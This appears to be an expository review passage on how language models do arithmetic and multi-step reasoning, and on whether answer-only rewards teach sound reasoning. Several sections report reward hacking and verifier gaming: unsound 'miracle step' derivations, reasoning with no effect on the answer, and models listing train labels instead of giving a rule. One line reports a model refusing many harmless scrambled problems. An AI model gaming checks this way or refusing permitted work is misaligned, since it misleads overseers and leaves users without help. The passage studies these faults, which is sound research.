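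Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single dial. Replacing their outputs with the formula's values did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five dials from the final scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only the five dials reduced the loss by 70%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than test accuracy because they show that the network depends on the rotations and on little else.

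Rotation is a general procedure, since the same few formulas give the answer for every pair, though a designer might have expected the network to add the numbers and subtract 113 when necessary. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a very different network that also grokked, an image generator that had to produce a picture of the answer.

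### What triggers the switch

To follow the change during training, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five dials left in the final scores, which shows how well the rotations work alone. They also measured it with only the dials removed, which shows how far the network can get on the training pairs by memory. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built up the rotations, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. The network had learned the general method well before any test of its answers could have revealed it.

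Weight decay appears to cause the switch. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the rotations do so with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), it did not happen.

The amount of data also matters. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, accuracy on the training pairs and on new pairs rose together, with no delay. This makes sense if memorising each extra pair takes more of the network's resources, while the rotations take the same amount however many pairs they cover. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly proposes that a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit has much effect on the loss.

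### Multiplication from familiar pieces

Large language models did not make such a switch on ordinary multiplication in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. The researchers also trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps of long multiplication gave the same pattern.

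They also continued training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no grokking. This does not directly contradict the result for modular addition, where the test pairs came from the same range of numbers as the training pairs. GPT-3 already did well on multiplication problems of that kind but lacked length generalisation, which Nanda and colleagues did not test.

A model can get parts of a product right without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of 347 × 29 must be 3, because 7 × 9 = 63. To predict which of these patterns a model would learn, Dziri and colleagues calculated how much a part $X$ of the input reveals about a part $Y$ of the answer:

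$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, which measures its uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. The ratio is 1 when $Y$ is the last digit of a product and $X$ is the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. It is also high when $Y$ is the first digit of the product and $X$ is the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned these patterns, along with others such as the size of the answer and the number of zeros at its end.

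Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models solved whole problems by matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training. A fragment is an intermediate result together with the steps that lead to it. For example, to calculate 7 × 49, one first works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. Fragments from problems that a model solved had appeared in its training data significantly more often than fragments from problems it got wrong.

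This correlation could have another explanation, since a model that had learned long multiplication imperfectly would also make fewer mistakes on the steps it had practised most. The researchers could not look inside the models to decide between the two explanations, but the written steps gave better evidence. Among correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from training, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the working. In those cases, the model cannot have reached the answer by carrying out its own written steps correctly.

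They also argued that long calculations are bound to fail. If a model gets each step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a wrong result becomes right again by luck with probability at most $c$, then the probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps satisfies

$$s_n \le (1 - \varepsilon - c)\,s_{n-1} + c.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $c$ close to zero, this allows about a 37% chance of success after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows only if the error rate stays above some fixed level and the model never notices its mistakes. A model that checks its work need not meet either condition.

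### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) chose language models with public weights so they could examine the models' internals. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured the effect on the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. From about halfway through the model, feed-forward networks at that position then produced the answer. Keeping only the important components preserved 96% of the model's performance, and only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were necessary.

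Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

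They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. It did not drop to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. In a second test, they chose the neurons separately for each problem. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to the problem reduced performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not.

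The model usually had relevant rules even for the problems it got wrong. Those problems had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Many rules also had gaps. For example, a neuron that responds to most even numbers may not respond to 226.

The rotation method also adds up partial evidence, since each dial alone gives several answers similar scores. But each dial follows one formula for every pair of numbers, while the heuristics in Llama3-8B covered some cases and missed others. The heuristics also developed differently from the rotation method, accumulating gradually in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers saved copies throughout training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy the researchers tested, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced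 an earlier method.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for rules that people can recognise, and might have missed others. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they could not work digit by digit. Other researchers have found more structured mechanisms, including separate pathways for separate digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence on how language models do arithmetic as divided and the question as still open. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact calculation can coexist in one model, and that the study's methods cannot rule out exact calculation.

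### Combinations missing from training

If a model only matches fragments, it should fail on a combination of operations it has never seen. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested this on small transformers using seven operators on the numbers 0 to 63. Five of the operators compare two numbers bit by bit. XOR, for example, turns 5 (000101) and 3 (000011) into 6 (000110). The other two shift a number's bits one place left or right.

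Each problem consists of five numbers, such as 5, 3, 18, 22 and 9. The network must find the two operators that turn 5, 3 and 18 into 22. The operators are XOR and OR, because 5 XOR 3 is 6, and 6 OR 18 is 22. It must then write out the first step, 5 XOR 3 = 6, and apply the second operator to that result and the last number, 6 OR 9 = 15. There are 49 ordered pairs of operators, and Gray withheld one pair from each training run. For example, a network might see XOR followed by every operator except OR, and OR after every operator except XOR.

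Gray analysed four of the withheld pairs in detail. The table shows the percentage of problems the networks solved, averaged over three runs, when they had to write out the calculation and when they only had to name the operators.

| Withheld pair | Calculation written out | Operators only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 | 29.1 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 | 14.5 |
| NAND (the opposite of AND), then OR | 54.4 | 33.3 |
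| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 | 6.1 |

Across all 49 pairs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 9.2% to 73.2% and averaged 41.8%. The best method that predicts from similar training examples averaged only 4.3% and never exceeded 18.2%. The networks had therefore learned something about the operators that carried over to new combinations. But they solved between 88% and 94% of problems with familiar pairs, so they had not learned to apply each operator equally well in every combination.

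The training data contained enough information to do much better than the network did. Gray also wrote a program that built a table for each operator from the training problems and then tried every pair. It scored at least 99.2% on each of the seven withheld pairs for which the paper lists its results. On the logic puzzles, BERT also fell short of a solution that could be identified from the training data.

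Gray suggests that operators that lose information leave more room for shortcuts. A right shift discards the last bit, so 6 (110) and 7 (111) both become 3 (11). A network can represent some numbers approximately and still get most of the training problems right, but the approximation fails when a new combination depends on the missing detail. This may explain the low score for a right shift followed by XOR, although Gray did not test this explanation separately. It fits other results less well. AND and the left shift also lose information, yet the networks solved 55.3% of the problems that combined them. The hardest pairs overall joined similar operators, such as OR and AND, which give the same result wherever two bits are equal. Few training problems distinguish such operators clearly.

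In another experiment, Gray tested a case where the most similar training examples suggest the wrong answer. The network had to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time, where each cell's next value is the XOR of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray removed one from the training loss. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three patterns that differ from it by one bit (110, 101 and 011) all give 0, so a method that relies on the most similar examples will predict 0.

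The network could still learn the missing value indirectly. It had to predict four steps ahead, and a wrong value in one step caused errors in later cells that did count towards the loss. In 47 of 60 longer training runs, it got at least 70% of the missing cases right, and the best runs reached 100%. Analysis of two perfect networks confirmed that they computed XOR. This refutes the view that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but it doesn't show how often large language models do more than that.

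### Questions that need two facts

Language models have to combine facts as well as operations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall the year, 1984, and then that year's host. But it may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without the year. It could also guess a country that is often the answer. To prevent the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

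*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) shows how strongly training can encourage such associations. It studied Coconut, a method that trains a model to reason with internal vectors instead of written words, on HotpotQA questions, which draw on two articles. When the training documents contained planted clues to the correct answer, the model scored nearly 100% on test questions with the same kind of clue, 13% without clues, and almost zero when the clues pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without planted clues scored just over 60% in all three tests.

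Invented facts make a cleaner test because no earlier text can link the first name to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts after learning both, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model can do genuine two-step reasoning without writing anything down, but knowing both facts does not guarantee that it can combine them.

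One reason may be the order in which a transformer processes information. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the middle fact correctly, but its later layers often did not use it. Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (November 2026) tested small models on questions whose middle item never appeared in a two-step training question. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. The researchers then built looped transformers that turn the middle item back into an ordinary input symbol before the second pass. Two of their three designs, trained only on the answers, answered almost all the questions.

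This suggests that the standard model's difficulty lies in passing the middle item to the part of the network that can look up the second fact. But the remedy did not last when Zhang and Chen trained their designs more realistically, to predict every word of a text as language models do. Accuracy on the new questions rose and then declined. The models still retained both facts but failed at the second step.

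Accuracy improves slowly with model size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on two-step questions about birth years. Only the largest transformers, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Commercial models do better. A typical question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Texts about Tesla probably rarely mention radon, so a simple association is unlikely to produce the answer. With no written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, while the older Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. This is real progress, but composing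 facts in a single pass is still far from reliable. When a model can write "Tesla died at 86" first, the second step only requires naming element 86.

### Changing the wording of mathematics problems

Researchers also test for shortcuts by changing a problem in ways that should not affect how to solve it. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the names and numbers, so a model that had memorised the original answer would fail on the new versions. Researchers can also add a clause that looks relevant but isn't. For example, a problem might say that Mia picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and that 4 of Tuesday's apples are small. The total is still 27, but a model that uses every number it is given might subtract 4. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026)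 reports that one such clause reduced accuracy by up to 65% in the GSM-Symbolic study.

Golsefid expanded 100 of the problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 variants of increasing severity and tested four models on them, all from before 2026. A model counted as having "collapsed" when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. The stronger models coped well with new wording, spelling mistakes and unusual formatting. GPT-4o mini collapsed on variants with added text that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily, so not all language models share this weakness.

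The performance of all four models collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions. That is weak evidence about their reasoning, because a model that obeys a misleading instruction may still know how to solve the problem. The models also tended to calculate an answer when a problem rested on an impossible premise, instead of pointing out the impossibility. This shared weakness is more relevant, because it is what we would expect if the form of a question were enough to trigger a familiar calculation.

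A model can fail these tests without making an arithmetic mistake. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared written reasoning with methods in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. PAL, one of the program-based methods, was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic, even though the computer does the arithmetic correctly. This is likely because the model sometimes translates the problem into the wrong program.

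The best evidence for models released in 2026 comes from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, without altering the mathematics. The researchers reversed the words, for example, or wrote the letters in a zigzag across a grid, and told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

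The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that their success does not depend on the familiar appearance of a problem. They could still be relying on memory, since the problems date from 2024 and 2025, and a model that unscrambles a problem could then recall its solution. The large drops for open-weight models may come from difficulty with the unscrambling rather than the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues therefore also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last one. Accuracy on the last problem still declined for all the open-weight models, which suggests that their earlier reasoning interfered with solving it.

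### Proofs that a computer can check

Current models also write long mathematical proofs in formal languages. A program checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a proof that merely resembles a correct one fails. These proofs show that language models can reason correctly over very many steps, at least when they can write the steps out.

They also show that the argument about accumulating errors stops applying when wrong steps are caught and retried. A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model can retry that step, it needs about 101 attempts on average to complete all 100.

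But a checked proof is equally valid whether the model worked systematically, adapted pieces of published proofs, or made many guesses until one passed the checker. We also can't tell from the proof how the same model subtracts 68 from 226 in a single pass, or whether it used the year when it answered a question about the Olympics. Finding this out requires experiments on the model itself, which Nanda and colleagues report took a great deal of manual work even for a one-layer network that adds numbers up to 112.

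## Supervising the steps or rewarding the answer

Language models usually solve long problems better when they write out their working than when they must answer at once. Designers can also use the working to teach the intended procedure, by giving feedback on each step (process supervision) instead of only on the final answer (outcome supervision). Both methods can raise accuracy, but a model may reach its answer differently from the steps it writes out.

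### What written steps add

A transformer can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before it writes a symbol, but it can then read that symbol back and continue from there on its next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares the written symbols to the state of a recurrent network. The benefit depends on how many symbols the transformer may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little and probably still cannot decide whether a directed path connects two nodes of a graph. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can solve more problems that require many successive steps.

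The chain task that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied is a simple example. The input lists the edges of two separate chains in any order, along with a starting node, and the model must name the last node in the starting node's chain. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this reliably in one pass once the chains are long enough, although a one-layer transformer can if it writes down each node along the way. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is unproved, and the result that five shuffled cups are hard to track depends on the same assumption.

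### When no small part of the input hints at the answer

Written steps can also make a procedure easier to find. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe and colleagues show why with a task about rings. A graph's $2m$ nodes form either one ring or two rings of $m$ nodes each. The model must say whether two marked nodes are on the same ring. If they are, they sit exactly opposite each other.

If $m$ is 4 and a learner looks at only three edges, it sees too few to close a ring of four or to join two nodes four edges apart, so every pattern of three edges is equally common in both cases. Counting the edges at each node doesn't help either, because every node has the same number. The learner needs at least four edges to get any clue to the answer, and in general at least $m$.

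Abbe and colleagues call this number the globality degree. It is the size of the smallest set $S$ of input symbols for which

$$I\big(X_S, \hat{P}_X;\, Y\big) \ge n^{-c}.$$

Here $X_S$ is the chosen symbols, $\hat{P}_X$ counts how often each symbol occurs in the whole input, $Y$ is the answer, $n$ is the input length and $c$ is a constant. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the chosen symbols and the counts reduce uncertainty about the answer. The researchers conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They call this limit the globality barrier and proved it for a version of the task with one ring or three, under simplified training. In their experiments, a transformer with ten million weights failed to learn the two-ring task within 100,000 training steps once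 $m$ reached 7.

The barrier disappears if the training data includes the steps of a walk round the ring. Starting from one marked node, the model writes the next node, then the next, until it reaches the other marked node or returns to the start. Each step only requires finding the edge that leaves the current node, and the globality degree drops to 3 however large the ring is. Transformers trained on these walks learned the task easily. The parity of $k$ chosen bits has a globality degree of $k$ (if $k$ is at most half the input length), but writing the running parity after each bit reduces it to 2.

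Globality does not explain every learning difficulty. Transformers often fail to learn the parity of a whole string, even though its globality degree is zero because the number of ones determines the parity. Sensitivity explains this failure better.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a model still can't learn the three-ring version if it may write intermediate symbols but training doesn't show it which ones to write. Outcome supervision may fail for the same reason, though the proof assumes random starting weights, which pretrained models don't have. Easy examples can also help, as they did in the chain task.

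A model trained on correct steps can still learn a procedure that works only at the lengths it saw in training. A transformer trained on six-step walks through graphs failed on twelve-step walks, although the graphs had the same number of nodes. Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an inductive scratchpad, which hides all but the latest step and renumbers the positions so that each step looks like the first. The scratchpad serves the same purpose as the recency bias that transformers needed to track automata. With the scratchpad, models trained on parity up to 30 bits worked up to 50 or 55, and models trained to add ten-digit numbers could add 18-digit ones.

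### Solving mazes with the wrong working

If written steps help because the model follows them, steps unrelated to the problem should not help. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mazes in a 30 × 30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights to write out A*'s search, called a trace, and then a path. They trained other models on paths alone, and a third group on swapped traces, where each maze came with the search from a different maze.

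A program checked every operation in the traces the models wrote. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as those in training.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Branching, no loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Branching, no loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
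| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze it is paired with, so training a model to imitate such traces does not teach it to store intermediate results in them. The improvement over 10.0% must come from something else, perhaps the extra computation the model does while writing the trace, or what it learns about grids in general. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces act like additions to the prompt that happen to improve the answer, but they call this speculative.

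An invalid trace is weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned A* than it may seem, because one wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. A model that got 0.1% of operations wrong would write a valid trace of 500 operations only about 61% of the time. But other results suggest that even the models trained on correct traces had not learned A*. One solved only 5 of 100 grids that had no maze, and often wrote until it ran out of space. Another, trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 symbols, solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 symbols.

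The swapped traces show that a gain in accuracy is not evidence that a model uses the procedure it writes down. Correct steps can still be useful, though. Transformers trained on forward-chaining proofs almost perfectly solved logic puzzles generated by two different sampling methods. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the steps a language model writes contribute to its answer, and that people can sometimes read them as a logical argument, but that they are not a faithful explanation of the computation.

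### Rewarding only the answer

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to each question, and a program gives a reward $R_i$ of 1 to those with the correct final answer and 0 to the rest. A common version, GRPO, then calculates an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes every word of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

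Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64, and four of its eight responses give 1/4. Two of the four divide the top and bottom by 16. The other two cross out the 6 in each number, which is invalid but happens to leave 1/4. All four have an advantage of 1, so training reinforces the invalid method as strongly as the correct one.

A reward based only on the final answer cannot distinguish two derivations that reach the same answer, much as training on labels alone can leave a neuro-symbolic model's concepts undetermined. More fractions would expose a model that simplifies by crossing out shared digits, because this method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Other flaws earn the same reward as sound reasoning. A model that tests a formula for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares it true for every $n$ is always marked correct if the formulas in its training questions are all true. More questions of that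 kind would not expose the flaw, but checking the derivation would, just as concept labels can rule out wrong concepts.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that more than one procedure can earn high reward, even in their chain task. A model that mostly steps backwards, and only occasionally forwards, eventually reaches the correct end and earns almost the full reward. Gradient descent still trained their one-layer network to go straight to the end.

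### Flawed working behind correct answers

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers from a four-billion-parameter model they trained with answer-only rewards. They found six kinds of flaw in the reasoning. The most common was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. The strangest was the "miracle step", where a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the correct result.

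To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many answers before the reinforcement learning began, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

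Stronger models had the same problem less often. They were tested on 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers all had flawed derivations. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. Rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

A derivation can also be irrelevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each point and made it answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of its final answer after $k$ of $T$ symbols, their measure of causal importance is

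$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. They also measured sufficiency, by testing whether a second model could reach the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question.

Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, rewarding only the answer. The causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly scored about five points higher than those trained to reason first. On the other tasks, models trained to reason first scored 18 points higher. So when a model can solve a task without written steps, answer-only rewards can lead it to write steps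 that have little effect on its answer.

The maze experiments allow a stricter test because a program can check each trace. After reinforcement learning on mazes with random walls, the model trained on correct traces found correct paths 89.1% of the time, up from 56.2%, but the share of those correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the branching mazes, validity stayed at about 97% to 98%. Rewarding the answer therefore does not always make the steps less valid, but the reward does not depend on whether they are valid.

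### Exploiting a weak checker

Some tasks ask for a rule as the final answer, and a weak checker accepts answers that contain no rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". A checker accepts this list if it only tests whether each train gets the right label.

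Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and cars and retesting the same answer. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because "train 0" no longer exists. On 1,000 tasks, they counted 4 such shortcuts from GPT-5, 83 from GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort and 368 from the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced none. Some answers were lists that looked like rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1 ...".

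The comparison between models cannot establish the cause, because OpenAI does not publish its training methods and the models differ in other ways. Two open models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, although a version of one with longer training produced 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in the checker. With the weak checker, the reward kept rising after about 250 steps, but the score under renaming levelled off. After 500 steps, the gap between the two was about 3.5 points out of 10. When training used the renamed trains, there was almost no gap.

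This is close to a reasoning shortcut in a neuro-symbolic model. The list fits every training label but lacks the intended meaning, and the remedy is to add a constraint that only a real rule can satisfy.

A checker can also make occasional mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how the average reward can rise while correctness falls, because the model learns to produce errors that the checker accepts. It proposes auditing some responses for true correctness and using the results to adjust training. This reduced the exploitation in simple simulated choice problems.

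### Evidence that answer-only rewards improve reasoning

Sound derivations lead to correct answers more often than unsound ones, so rewarding answers should favour sound derivations on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a theorem. Let $p$ be the share of responses with a sound derivation, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances that a sound and an unsound derivation give the correct answer. With many responses per question, the average advantages are

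$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound derivations more common.

But the average advantage of unsound derivations can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose 20% of responses are sound, 20% recall the correct answer and invent the working, and 60% are wrong. Then $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, so the theorem applies. The average advantage is about 1.22 for sound responses and −0.31 for unsound ones, but the recalled answers also have an advantage of 1.22. If nothing else separates the two, both grow until each makes up half of the responses. Every unsound response then gives the correct answer, so $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ and training no longer favours sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce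 incorrect reasoning.

Their experiments were more encouraging than this example. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, giving each version up to 1,024 attempts per question. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up given enough attempts. When a smaller language model also had to approve the derivation, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems appeared after the original model's training data ended, so memorised answers cannot explain the lead on those problems. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included physics.

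When they repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers that had sound derivations rose steadily from the start. One possible reason is that a valid method helps with many more questions than a recalled answer, which helps with only one. But even once the model was answering almost all of the easier training questions correctly, many of its correct answers to them still had flawed derivations. We would expect this, because nearly all the responses to those questions then earn the same reward, whether or not their derivations are sound.

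Other researchers doubt that RLVR adds new reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR makes correct responses more likely but reduces the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In one manual check, the original model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 questions it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. These checks were small, but people did them, whereas Wen and colleagues relied mainly on a language model for theirs.

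Two narrower studies also found limits. On school mathematics problems, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made neighbouring steps more consistent with each other, but warns that a consistent derivation can still be wrong as a whole. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but the way its activations represented an arithmetic error did not change.

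### Rewarding the steps

Unlike answer-only rewards, step rewards can distinguish between two derivations that reach the same answer, but it is difficult to find a reliable grader. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a program that compares final answers is hard to fool if the checker is trustworthy, but it does not show which steps helped. A process reward model scores each step, but it is also a trained network, so it can be biased and the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

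Early studies disagreed about whether supervising steps works better than rewarding answers. Uesato and colleagues found similar error rates for the two methods on school mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) later trained a grader on human labels for individual steps and used it to choose among many solutions to competition problems. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), this solved 78% of the test questions, substantially more than a grader trained on final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the disagreement to scale, because its own results also showed little difference between the methods when there were few step labels.

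There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar accuracy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the data cover enough of the possible responses, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. But this guarantee is about how much reward a model earns, and a flawed derivation with the right answer can still earn full reward.

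A crude step reward can make derivations worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics and rewarded it for the proportion of its steps that matched a reference solution. Its accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when only the answer was rewarded. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its derivations were logically well formed, compared with 40% for answer-only rewards, and it wrote long solutions with repeated and contradictory steps. A reward with 90% weight on the steps and 10% on the answer gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% well-formed derivations. The sample is small, and the paper's abstract wrongly credits the steps-only reward with better derivations, so this is only weak evidence for combining the two rewards.

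*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clearer reason to combine step and answer rewards: step graders may reward fluent but incorrect solutions. Its method adjusts the step scores according to whether the final answer was right, and accuracy improved on several mathematics benchmarks.

Mang and colleagues made the grader more specific. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score whole solutions against it. Training on these scores instead of answer-only rewards raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer, more detailed solutions.

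Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so the same model influenced both the training and the test. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human experts and found no bias towards their method. However, 17.6% of the solutions that received the scoring model's highest score were flawed.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make a model use its reasoning that take fewer resources. The first was to train it on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where their two measures, causal importance and sufficiency, had been close to zero, 64 examples per task raised them to about 0.4 and 0.65. The second was to add either measure to the answer reward, which improved both measures while accuracy stayed similar. A model could inflate the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gain remained when the researchers removed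 such copies. Neither measure requires the steps to be correct, so a model could score well by relying on a clearly written mistake.

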